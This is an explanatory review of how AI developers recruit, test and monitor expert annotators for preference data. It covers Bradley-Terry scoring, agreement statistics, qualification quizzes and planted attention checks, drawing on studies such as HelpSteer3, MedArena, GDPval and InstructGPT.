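# The reliability of expert annotators for subjective preference data

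## Expert preference labels and what it means to trust them

A preference label is a recorded judgement that one output of an AI model is better than another, or a score for how good a single output is. AI developers pay people, called annotators, to produce these labels in bulk, and use the labels to train and rank models. Developers look for annotators with professional knowledge when an untrained reader would judge badly, as with medical advice, legal drafting or long stretches of code. Preference labels matter most where no program can check the answer. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it cannot determine whether a story holds the reader's interest or whether a letter to a frightened patient has the right tone.

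### From a prompt to a trained model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the chip maker NVIDIA built a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons. A chemistry question, for example, is drawn from a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and two different models from a pool of 17 each write an answer. Three to five annotators then read the pair independently. Annotators for science questions must hold a degree in a relevant subject, and those for code must have work experience in software engineering. They may search the internet but may not consult a language model. Each annotator picks one of seven options and justifies the choice in a sentence or two. Six options run from "response 1 is much better" (−3) to "response 2 is much better" (+3), with no zero, and the seventh rejects both answers as invalid.

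Suppose four annotators score a pair of responses −2, −2, −1 and +3. Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that are closest together, so they drop the +3. The remaining scores average −1.67, which rounds to −2, meaning that response 1 is better. They discard the pair if any annotator rejected both responses, or if the three closest scores are more than two points apart. The rule drops the +3 whether the annotator who chose it was careless or was the only one to spot an error in response 1.

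The remaining labels are used to train a reward model, which assigns a single score to an output for a given prompt. Wang and colleagues built theirs from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available language model. They then had the same Llama model write new answers to the reward model's training prompts, scored those answers with the reward model, and trained the Llama model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. No expert reads the answers at this stage, so the annotators' knowledge affects the final model only through the reward model's scores.

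Researchers can also use preference labels to rank finished models. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a website where clinicians entered their own medical questions, saw answers from two randomly chosen models, and chose one answer, a tie or neither. They used the 1,571 choices from 357 users to rank 12 models.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Both uses usually pass through the same piece of statistics, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every output a hidden score and ties the chance of a choice to the gap between two scores. In the form that Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, use, the probability that an annotator prefers output A to output B for a prompt x is

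$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where r is the hidden score. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. A gap of 1 gives 73 percent, a gap of 2 gives 88 and a gap of 3 gives 95.

Training works backwards from choices to scores. Only the choices are observed, so the developer looks for the scores that would have made them most probable. For a reward model, this means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the output the annotator preferred and y⁻ is the one they rejected. For a league table, each model gets one score across all its contests. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score has no effect, and a reward of 4.2 means nothing by itself. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a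 reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training and by the behaviour it leads to.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions the Bradley–Terry model makes about annotators: their preferences never form a cycle, a single score for each response captures those preferences, only the difference between two scores matters, and all annotators share the same scores. Real preferences can violate each of these assumptions. A lawyer may prefer memo A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A because C is half the length. The model allows for an occasional cycle by chance, but no set of scores can reproduce one that keeps recurring.

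The assumption that it makes no difference who is judging is most troublesome for expert labels. If half the lawyers on a panel strongly prefer memo A and half strongly prefer memo B, the two memos get equal scores, just as they would if every lawyer had tossed a coin. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that choices between pairs cannot, in general, identify the types of annotator who made them; doing so requires rankings of three or more outputs. The textbook model has no term for the individual annotator, but some researchers add one. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) multiplies in an effort parameter that runs from 0, for someone labelling at random, to 1, for someone who behaves as the textbook model assumes, and *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) fits separate parameters for each clinician.

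Fitting the plain version to data that violate it still produces scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that these scores match the observed choices as closely as any scores can, with the most frequently compared pairs counting most. The scores are a reasonable summary of the data, but their existence is not evidence that annotators had anything like them in mind. The usual procedure also assumes that annotators have settled preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Position*.

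### Reliability and validity

An annotator who always picks the longer answer will pick the same one if she sees the pair again a month later, and a second annotator with the same habit will always agree with her. Their labels are perfectly reliable, meaning that repeating the measurement gives the same result whether the same person or someone else does it. But the labels are useless to a developer who wants to know which answer is medically sound, because they lack validity, which is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure.

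The usual statistics all measure reliability. Self-consistency is how often an annotator gives the same judgement when shown the same item again. Inter-rater agreement is how often different annotators give the same judgement on the same item. Chance-corrected agreement is inter-rater agreement minus the matches that guessing would produce. The correction can be large. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates judged which of two arguments would be more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, when coin tosses would have matched on about 90. Agreement can also rise because the developer has removed disagreements from the data. Wang and colleagues credit the high agreement in their data partly to removing outlying labels and disputed pairs.

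Expert preferences can track length. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had a language model write legal work at three levels of quality and asked 51 practising lawyers to choose between pairs. The lawyers picked the intended better version 66.9 percent of the time. The better versions were mostly longer, so the researchers ran 300 further comparisons in which they reversed which version was longer. They estimate that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance tracked length. The 66.9 percent figure therefore cannot show by itself that the lawyers were responding to legal quality. Nor does the estimate prove that they were biased, since a memo that covers the edge cases has to be longer than one that ignores them.

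Two medical studies give mixed evidence on how far to trust clinicians' preferences. Clinicians on MedArena preferred longer answers (a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804), but length no longer predicted their choices once Wu and colleagues controlled for which models were competing and for formatting such as bold text and lists. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians choose between answers and also rate both for safety. Depending on the safety criterion, the preferred answer scored no higher than the rejected one in 39 to 46 percent of choices. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it includes ties, and two harmless answers ought to tie on harmlessness. The preferred answer scored strictly worse in only 2 to 4 percent of choices. Still, a developer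 who saw only the preferences would not know which ones reflected a difference in safety.

A reward model can also learn to prefer wordier answers. Wang and colleagues trained one on their English-language labels. It chose the correct answer 84.6 percent of the time when both answers were concise, but 59.8 percent of the time when the wrong one was wordier.

Repeating the question will not expose this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which an annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative when the developer meant emotionally supportive. That annotator may be careful and completely consistent and still measure the wrong thing. To catch this, a developer needs evidence from outside the labels, and the most common substitute is the annotator's standing as an expert.

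### What makes someone an expert

"Expert" has at least three meanings. It can describe someone who holds a credential, such as a medical licence or a law degree, someone whose peers recognise them as good at the job, or someone who performs measurably better than others on the task. Recruiters mostly check the credential because it is the easiest to verify. MedArena confirmed the status of American clinicians through a professional network or their national provider number, and asked foreign clinicians for credentials but did not verify them.

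*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) examined how experts' experience and peer ratings relate to their accuracy. It studied 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. After brief introductions, participants privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on factual questions from their own field. They then answered five to ten such questions, whose answers the organisers could look up. People with more years of experience got higher ratings from their peers in every workshop, and self-ratings correlated strongly with peer ratings (0.85). But peer ratings had no statistically significant relation to accuracy in any workshop. Every group included someone whose answers were consistently close to the truth, but identifying that person required testing.

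The groups were small, with 13 to 25 people each, but in most of them the better-regarded participants came slightly closer to the truth, so a modest link may exist. Credentials can be a better guide to accuracy. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, a study of judgements about wound images, people with a formal qualification in the relevant speciality reached 85 percent accuracy, and qualification was a significant predictor of accuracy while years of work were not. However, *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* found no link between education, publications or experience and success at predicting which research findings would replicate. Perhaps the results differ because a wound-care qualification trains people in the judgement being tested, while a doctorate seldom includes practice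 in forecasting replications. If so, a credential is useful to the extent that its holder learned the skills the annotation task requires.

### Three kinds of question

Annotators can only perform better against some standard, and that standard depends on the question. Developers call the answers they treat as correct "ground truth", whatever the subject. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are. How far preference data fall short of ground truth varies.

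Some questions have a checkable answer. The right dose, for example, depends on the drug and the patient, and an annotator judging it can be mistaken. Developers hire experts for such questions because they can find an error in fluent prose faster than anyone else. One MedArena user rejected an answer because it described a balloon-shaped structure in a brain-tissue image, when the image showed the flame-shaped tangles typical of Alzheimer's disease. If two pathologists disagree about what that image shows, at least one is wrong, and a better-qualified panel should make fewer errors.

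Other questions, such as whether a teaching plan or a research idea will work, can't be answered yet, and developers use expert forecasts because waiting for the answer is slow. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one idea, spending around 100 hours on it. Before the work, expert reviewers gave AI-written ideas an average of 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and human-written ones 4.8. Reviewers who saw the finished projects gave the AI-written ideas 4.1 and the human-written ones 4.8. This difference is too small to be conclusive, but the AI-written ideas no longer had the higher score.

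Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked panels of five researchers which of two published ideas had done better in experiments. The majority was right on 22 of 45 pairs, which is about chance. Individual panellists agreed with their panel's majority 75 percent of the time, but random guessing would produce about 69 percent agreement because each panellist's own vote counts toward the majority. Education experts did better in *Edustories* (2026), predicting the outcomes of real classroom cases with 57 to 64 percent accuracy.

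Even once the outcome is known, it may be the wrong standard for judging an expert's label. Yang and colleagues observe that a strong legal brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win because the law favours its side. Labels for which brief is better therefore need a different ground truth from labels for which side will win.

Other labels record judgements of taste or value, such as which of two stories is better or how firmly a chatbot should steer a distressed user towards help. Developers hire novelists and psychiatrists to make these judgements because practised judges notice more, and because their professions have standards that the developers want the model to meet. No independent fact can show these judgements to be wrong, so the ground truth is whatever the chosen experts decide, and a different panel can change it. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*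 (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists used the same guide to score chatbot replies about mental health. Their scores agreed poorly, and interviews traced the differences to coherent but incompatible views of good care.

If the distinction is sound, experts should agree more when they can check more of what they are judging, and to some extent they do. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts. The gap is modest, probably because a report's subject is only a rough guide to how much of the judgment can be checked. Legal reports, for example, also differ in emphasis and style.

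Most real pairs mix all three. Two answers about a cancer treatment may differ in a dose, in how they predict the patient will respond, and in how frankly they discuss the odds of survival, but the annotator records only one choice. Unless the developer also asks for reasons, nobody can tell which difference decided that choice. Clinicians on MedArena had the option of giving a reason, and did so for 153 of their 1,571 choices. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy.

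## Qualification tests for expert annotators

A qualification test is one that annotators must pass before they start the real work. Developers use one because credentials and reputation, as described above, are weak evidence of how well someone will judge a particular kind of output. But a test with ten easy questions and an answer key written by the developer's own staff can pass poor annotators and fail good ones.

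### From application to admission

Recruitment usually starts with credentials. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of how well AI agents reproduce published research on language models, used 30 specialists who each met at least two of three conditions: a doctorate or several peer-reviewed publications, two first-author papers at leading venues within five years, or a record of reviewing for such venues. A recruiter can check these credentials in minutes, but they don't show how well a specialist will score code.

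Some projects then interview candidates. An interview helps to expose an inflated résumé, though a fluent candidate may still judge outputs badly. Training comes next, usually through written guidelines with worked examples. For *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) recruited crowd workers to rate article summaries. They illustrated each criterion with good and bad examples, then had candidates restate the instructions in their own words before rating anything.

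A qualification quiz can test knowledge or judgement. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026) measures how well videos made from research papers teach their content, and its annotators had to answer seven of ten background questions about a paper correctly before they could rate videos about it. This keeps out people who would blame a video for gaps in their own knowledge, but someone can know the subject and still be a poor judge of teaching. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, tested judgement directly. Three candidates with doctorates read ten exchanges between a student and a tutor, each labelled with a risk category, and had to judge correctly whether the label applied in at least eight. All three passed, as did 24 of the 33 crowd workers who took a simplified version.

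The last step is a trial batch that resembles the real work in length as well as content. Of the 200 people who took Zhang and colleagues' quiz, 26 passed and went on to a batch of ten tasks lasting about an hour, and 12 finished it. One of the 12 had passed the quiz's check that people were reading but submitted most of their ratings in less time than it takes to read the article. Removing that person raised the group's Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.40 to 0.45.

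### GDPval

OpenAI recruited professionals to contribute to *GDPval*, a benchmark of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Applicants needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and a résumé showing recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They then had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10 percent of applicants qualified to contribute tasks, and the experts averaged 14 years' experience.

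These requirements applied to the people who wrote the tasks. OpenAI brought in additional experts from the same occupations to judge the results, so the screening is only indirect evidence about the judges. Each judge saw a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by a human professional, then ranked the pieces and explained the ranking in detail. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Judges could sometimes guess which model had produced a piece, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

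Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict H as 1 if the judge preferred the model's work, 0 if the judge preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two judges on one piece of work is

$$A = 1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

Opposite verdicts therefore count as 0, and a tie against a clear preference counts as one half. Across the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, excluding a few that its software could not handle, agreement averaged 71 percent between experts and 66 percent between experts and an automated judge based on GPT-5. Judges who chose among the three verdicts at random, with equal probability, would score 56 percent, so the experts were about 15 points above that level and the automated judge about 10.

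In a follow-up, OpenAI took tasks on which an expert had ranked GPT-5's work below the human's and asked other experts in the same occupation how bad the failure was. In about 23 percent of their ratings, these experts said GPT-5's work was better than the human's.

Professionals evidently disagree a good deal even when they are strictly recruited. Some of this disagreement is probably legitimate, because the judges weighed style, format and relevance as well as correctness. OpenAI did not have a less carefully chosen group judge the same work, so it is unknown whether strict recruitment reduced the disagreement.

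### InstructGPT and Llama 2

Earlier projects screened general readers and relied more openly on agreement with the developer. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers gave Scale AI, a labelling company, written instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had judged themselves.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI tested candidate annotators for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked several model answers to the same request, and OpenAI compared their flags and rankings with its researchers' own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers scored out of 7, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI aimed for 75 percent agreement on flagging and ranking and a writing score of 6, but treated these as soft cut-offs.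 It made the final choice subjectively and hired about 40 people.

Meta's tests for *Llama 2* (2023) were longer:

| Test | Content | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing, 50 minutes | 90% on the first part, then an average score of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two writing samples | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80% of answers, and 4 out of 5 for writing |
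| 3 | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with the team's preferences on more than 26 |
| 4 | Replies to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average score above 4 |

The people who supplied Meta's preference labels may not all have taken these tests. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, thinks the tests may have applied only to people who wrote example answers, although two of the tests involved ranking. Chalkidis surveyed the public documents behind six model families from five companies and found substantial detail about screening only in the early documents. Anthropic's 2022 work did not filter annotators by agreement. Later reports from the same companies contain little or nothing about how they select annotators, so public knowledge of their screening is several years old.

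### What a pass mark can establish

Consider a ten-question quiz with a pass mark of eight, like the one in *SafeTutors*. If a candidate answers each question correctly with probability p, and the questions are independent and equally hard, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

A strong candidate who is right 90 percent of the time passes the quiz with probability 0.93, while a weaker one who is right 70 percent of the time passes with probability 0.38. If half the applicants are strong and half are weak, weak candidates make up 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.93), or about 29 percent, of those who pass.

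A higher pass mark cuts it further, at the cost of turning away strong candidates. Extra questions help without that cost:

| Questions | Pass mark | Strong candidates who pass | Weak candidates who pass | Weak share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 38% | 29% |
| 10 | 9 | 74% | 15% | 17% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 24% | 20% |
| 50 | 40 | 99% | 8% | 7% |
| 100 | 80 | 99.9% | 2% | 2% |

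The share of weak annotators among those who pass also depends on who applies. If earlier checks have produced a pool that is 90 percent strong, only about 4 percent of those who pass the original quiz are weak. If just 20 percent of applicants are strong, 62 percent of those who pass are weak. Passing the same quiz can therefore be much better evidence of ability on one platform than on another, and a low admission rate may only show that many unsuitable people applied. Allowing a second attempt also helps weak candidates, who have a 62 percent chance of passing at least one of two different versions of the quiz.

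Developers could solve most of this with a 50-question test if the questions were quick to answer. In *GDPval*, however, experts spent an average of 109 minutes reviewing a piece of work for the first time. At that pace, fifty comparisons would take about 90 hours and ten would take about 18. A long test for such work therefore has to use tasks that are shorter and simpler than the work itself.

### Clear questions and close calls

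The calculation assumes that candidates are as accurate on the job as on the quiz. This is doubtful when the quiz questions have obvious answers, since much of the real work is comparing two good outputs.

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), six German speakers who were recruited online and were not professional experts labelled TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not. An independent specialist then relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the annotators' answers. The specialist agreed with the majority on 96 percent of the comments where the annotators had been unanimous and 72 percent of those where they had split.

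Suppose this specialist had to take a ten-question quiz to get the job, with a pass mark of eight. The specialist would pass more than 99 times in 100 if the questions came from the unanimous comments, but only 43 times in 100 if they came from the split comments and the majority's answers were the key. An employer would therefore learn almost nothing from the easy quiz about how a candidate handles contested comments, while the hard quiz would reject a competent judge more often than not.

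The same problem affects preference labels. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that OpenAI researchers comparing pairs of summaries agreed with one another about 80 percent of the time on the easiest kind of comparison and 65 percent on the hardest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement reached about 95 percent. Test writers could use discussion to write an answer key for close calls, but a candidate's wrong answer may only mean that the candidate did not hear the argument that settled the question.

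### Agreement with the researchers

When a test question has no independent answer, the developer's own staff often write the answer key. Candidates then pass by choosing the answers the staff would have chosen.

Suppose the guidelines do not say whether a medical answer should open with its caveats. Among qualified candidates, 60 percent think it should and 40 percent think it should not, so two people picked at random agree 52 percent of the time. The researchers prefer caveats first and write the test's answer key to match. If the test admits 90 percent of the candidates who share their preference and 30 percent of those who do not, 82 percent of the admitted group prefer caveats first, and two members picked at random agree 70 percent of the time. The test has raised agreement by 18 percentage points without making anyone a better judge, and a reader who sees only the final figure could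 easily mistake it for professional consensus.

Meta's third test shows how demanding such a standard can be. Candidates had to match Meta's key on "more than 26" of 31 questions, which means at least 27, or 87 percent. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with one another on 73 percent of comparisons in the main sample. A candidate who matched Meta's key at that rate would pass about 5 percent of the time. The chance of passing rises to 23 percent at 80 percent agreement, and to 98 percent at 95 percent agreement, the rate OpenAI's researchers reached after discussion. The tasks were different, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that candidates who passed either faced unusually clear questions or had learned to judge them as Meta's team did.

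Experiments partly support the idea that this kind of selection inflates agreement. Zhang and colleagues scored their quiz against their own ratings. On a later task, workers who had passed the whole process reached an alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.08 for workers who had not taken part. Shared views are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the unselected group probably included many careless people. During the quiz, excluding workers who failed the attention check raised average alpha from 0.25 to 0.41.

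Zhang and colleagues' selection process produced consistent ratings, but they could not show that those ratings were accurate. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between the selected workers' ratings and expert judgements was 0.03, with a 95 percent interval from −0.61 to 0.65. That interval is compatible with anything from strong disagreement to good agreement.

Screening annotators does not guarantee that they will agree more often. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, and its members agreed with one another 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the screened group. The groups may have judged different material, so screening did not necessarily lower agreement. The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT's answers about as often as the screened group did, which partly addresses a concern raised in *Fine-Tuning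 Language Models from Human Preferences* that a model trained and evaluated by the same people may only have learned their quirks.

The answer key can also come from an AI model. *Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset of car features mentioned in advertisements, compared 44 annotator accounts with a language model's labels and, where possible, with other annotators. A rule set in advance would have removed only accounts that did badly on both comparisons, but it flagged none. The researchers then manually reviewed two accounts that did badly against the model alone, confirmed that both had misread the task, and removed them. They replaced the 30 affected records with the model's labels, which was bound to raise agreement between humans and the model. That agreement rose from 0.687 to 0.693, while agreement among the humans did not change. The manual review is therefore better evidence for the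 removals than the rise in agreement.

### When a shared reading is a fair requirement

Developers can reasonably reply that they are paying annotators to apply a particular set of guidelines, and that someone who applies a different standard, however thoughtfully, is answering a different question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that early projects had a mismatch between what researchers wanted and what annotators labelled. A later team reduced it with detailed instructions, regular feedback and ongoing contact with the researchers.

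The exclusions by Hakimi and colleagues support the reply but also show its limits. They recruited eight people and gave them a 50-comment qualification round. The guidelines asked first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. They excluded one candidate who passed two of three attention checks, below the required 80 percent. With only three checks, one mistake was enough to fail. They excluded another who passed the attention checks but agreed with the others barely more than chance on the second question, with an average kappa (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.13.

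A candidate with a kappa of 0.13 may have misunderstood the second question, or may understand it and hold a consistent minority view of where criticism of policy turns into hostility towards people. Asking for the candidate's reasons on a few comments might show which is the case.

Hakimi and colleagues kept one annotator who was clearly stricter than the rest, marking 34 to 37 percent of comments as hostile in the later rounds, while most of the others marked well under 30 percent. The annotator was stricter mainly on a few subjects, above all welfare and economic competition, and stayed close to the group on clear-cut comments. This annotator seems to have had a definite view on the contested question of what counts as hostile, which is a reason to keep someone if the labels are supposed to reflect the range of reasonable opinion.

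The instructions may also be at fault. In an earlier pilot, ten other annotators had the same written guidelines but were asked only whether the comment was anti-immigrant. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.18. For the next pilot, the researchers split the question in two and recruited new annotators, whose agreement was 0.49. The new group had also been through the exclusions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the wording alone. But a developer who had simply dismissed the low scorers in the first pilot might never have found out that the question was confusing.

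It is therefore fair to require candidates to interpret the guidelines the same way when the guidelines determine the answer and candidates have had a chance to learn them. If the guidelines always rank harmless answers above harmful ones, a candidate who ranks a harmful answer first has made a mistake, and an examiner can cite the rule. Requiring agreement is much harder to justify when the answer key records a preference that the guidelines leave open, and hardest when the candidates know more than the people who wrote the key. For example, a developer that hires oncologists because its engineers cannot judge cancer advice loses the expertise it needs if it rejects those who disagree with the engineers' rankings.

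Even a fair test covers only the guidelines in force when candidates take it. OpenAI revised its instructions for InstructGPT throughout the project. Annotators prioritized helpfulness when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Even an annotator who had fully mastered the first priorities would have had to unlearn them for the final evaluations.

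Developers can also measure how much excluding annotators changes their results. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of automated judges, a separate team managed the annotators. The team could remove someone for failing attention checks or disagreeing with colleagues, but not for reasons involving the measures being compared. It removed one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result from 72.4 to 72.3 percent.

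## Attention checks, gold questions and other planted items

A qualification test shows how someone worked while trying to get the job. Developers check whether that person still reads the outputs a month later by mixing planted items into the real work, each with an acceptable answer fixed in advance. Continued checking matters because a few annotators often do much of the work. At WMT 2026, the latest round of a yearly machine-translation evaluation, 383 people judged 102,060 ordinary items, and *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the busiest annotator supplied 3.8 percent of the annotations, almost 15 times the average share.

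### Instructed-answer checks

The simplest planted item is an instruction to give a particular answer. In *ConVAWG* (2026), a project on artificial dialogues about violence against women and girls, annotators sometimes saw an instruction, headed "ATTENTION CHECK", to tick the box beside a quoted line. Those who missed more than two could be excluded. Hakimi and colleagues hid such instructions among their TikTok comments, about ten per 100 comments in the qualification round, five in the pilot and three in the main round.

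These checks catch people who click without reading. They miss most other problems, because an annotator can scan for the instruction and skim everything else, and an AI agent can also follow the instruction. Careful reading doesn't guarantee good judgement either. All six of Hakimi and colleagues' annotators passed every check in the main round, including the unusually strict one described above.

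A few passes are weak evidence even of reading. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an inattentive annotator as someone who judges some items properly and tosses a coin on the rest. Suppose an annotator reads 80 percent of two-option items and guesses the other 20 percent. If the checks are indistinguishable from other items, the chance of answering one correctly is

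$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

and the chance of passing three out of three is 0.9³, or 73 percent. A developer who relies on three checks will therefore keep nearly three-quarters of such annotators, and a tenth of their labels on clear-cut items will be wrong.

As with quiz questions, more checks separate good annotators from poor ones better, provided the developer forgives an occasional slip. The table compares this annotator with a careful one who answers 2 percent of checks wrongly by accident:

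| Planted items | Mistakes allowed | Careful annotators who pass | Annotators guessing 20% who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 94% | 73% |
| 20 | 1 | 94% | 39% |
| 50 | 3 | 98% | 25% |
| 100 | 5 | 98% | 6% |

A hundred planted items add little work when each is a short comment, but they are infeasible when each comparison takes as long as those in *GDPval*.

### Gold questions disguised as ordinary work

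A gold question has a fixed answer but doesn't tell the annotator which option to choose, so the annotator has to read the material to get it right. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a project that collected ratings of how offensive tweets were, in batches of 40 questions. Each batch contained one instructed check, two repeated tweets and two tweets that the researchers had already labelled and chosen because they expected nobody to disagree with the labels. The researchers threw out every batch with two or more mistakes on these five items, which removed 12 percent of the data.

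Using the repeats to test attention is risky because a careful annotator can change her mind about a borderline tweet. If she gives the same answer to such tweets 80 percent of the time, and both repeats in a batch are borderline, she will change both answers and lose the batch 4 percent of the time, even when she is paying attention.

Meta used gold questions for Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). The researchers told annotators to follow their own opinions and values, so ordinary items could not have an answer key. They therefore built gold questions in which only one response was relevant to the request, making it the right choice whatever the annotator's values. If the user wanted an essay for a school science project, for example, one response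 was an essay and the others were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke.

These tests made up 9.4 percent of the tasks in a training phase, and the researchers removed anyone who failed two or more. Each annotator had to complete ten training tasks, so each saw about one test on average. Unless some people saw many more tests than others, the two-failure rule can't have removed many annotators.

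A second rule applied to "queues", groups of 500 annotators who shared a country and language. A queue could not start the main work until its members had together passed at least 85 percent of their attention tests. This standard is loose. Someone choosing at random among four responses passes a quarter of the time, so a queue can reach 85 percent with a fifth of its members guessing on every test, if everyone else passes them all. The rule is better suited to finding a general problem, such as a confusing interface or a bad translation, than to finding individuals who guess.

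Over the whole project, Meta removed more than 350 annotators who had failed multiple quality or performance checks. These checks included audits of written reasons, so the figure does not show how many people failed the attention tests.

### Deliberately worsened outputs

With a gold question, the developer compares the annotator's answer with a key. The developer can also plant an output and a deliberately damaged copy of it, then compare the annotator's scores for the two. Yvette Graham and colleagues developed a method of this kind for machine translation, and the WMT evaluations adopted it. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), which describes the annotation platform used at WMT 2026, cites their work as a precedent for the platform's attention checks.

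In the original method, crowd workers score 100 translations, one per screen, by moving a slider from 0 to 100. Seventy are real machine translations. The other 30 are planted: damaged versions of ten of the 70, exact repeats of ten more, and human translations of the same source sentences as another ten. At least 40 translations separate each planted item from its counterpart, which makes the first score hard to remember.

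Software damages the planted translations differently depending on what workers are asked to judge. When they judge whether a translation keeps the meaning, the software deletes a run of words, such as four from a 12-word sentence or about a fifth of the words from a sentence of more than 20. When they judge fluency, it copies two words into places where they do not belong.

The researchers then calculate two sets of differences for each worker:

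$$d_i = \text{score(original)}_i - \text{score(damaged)}_i, \qquad r_j = \text{score(first showing)}_j - \text{score(repeat)}_j$$

A Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares two sets of numbers by their order, checks whether a worker's score drops for damaged translations are reliably larger than the differences between their scores for repeated ones. The researchers keep the worker's scores if the p-value is below 0.05. A worker whose scores differ by 10 points between repeats will probably pass if their scores drop by 35 for damaged translations, but probably fail if they drop by only 12. Because the test uses only these differences, harsh and lenient workers can both pass, and nobody has to decide what score a translation deserves.

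The researchers recognised that some honest workers would fail, so they discarded those workers' scores but still paid them. They refused payment only when someone was almost certainly cheating, for example by giving nearly the same average score to human, machine and damaged translations. When they raised the fee for 100 translations from between 50 and 90 cents to a dollar or more, they attracted more people whose work they had to pay for but could not use.

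The workers who passed produced useful results. When the researchers repeated the Spanish–English part of the 2012 WMT evaluation with crowd workers, they confirmed the original ranking of the translation systems. This is better evidence than the pass rate because it compares the workers' scores with other people's judgements.

A worker who notices that a fifth of a sentence is missing may still be unable to choose between two good translations. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) created subtler damage in *REBEAL* to test automatic scoring programs. They scrambled letters, reversed the meaning of sentences by adding or removing "not", and swapped names, so that a painting by Vicente Siso became one by Pablo Picasso. To check a sample, they showed native speakers the source text with the damaged and undamaged versions. On average, the speakers preferred the undamaged version in 99.8 percent of pairs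 and called the rest ties.

Such near-unanimity makes these pairs fair tests of attention, but it also means they can't rank competent annotators, who would all get almost full marks. The type of damage determines which kind of carelessness a pair exposes. An annotator who reads only for fluency would notice scrambled letters but could easily miss the Picasso error, because that sentence reads well. A developer of medical AI could similarly multiply a dose by ten in one of two otherwise identical answers. A clinician who read closely would reject that answer, but a careful general reader might see nothing wrong.

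### Hidden references and anchors

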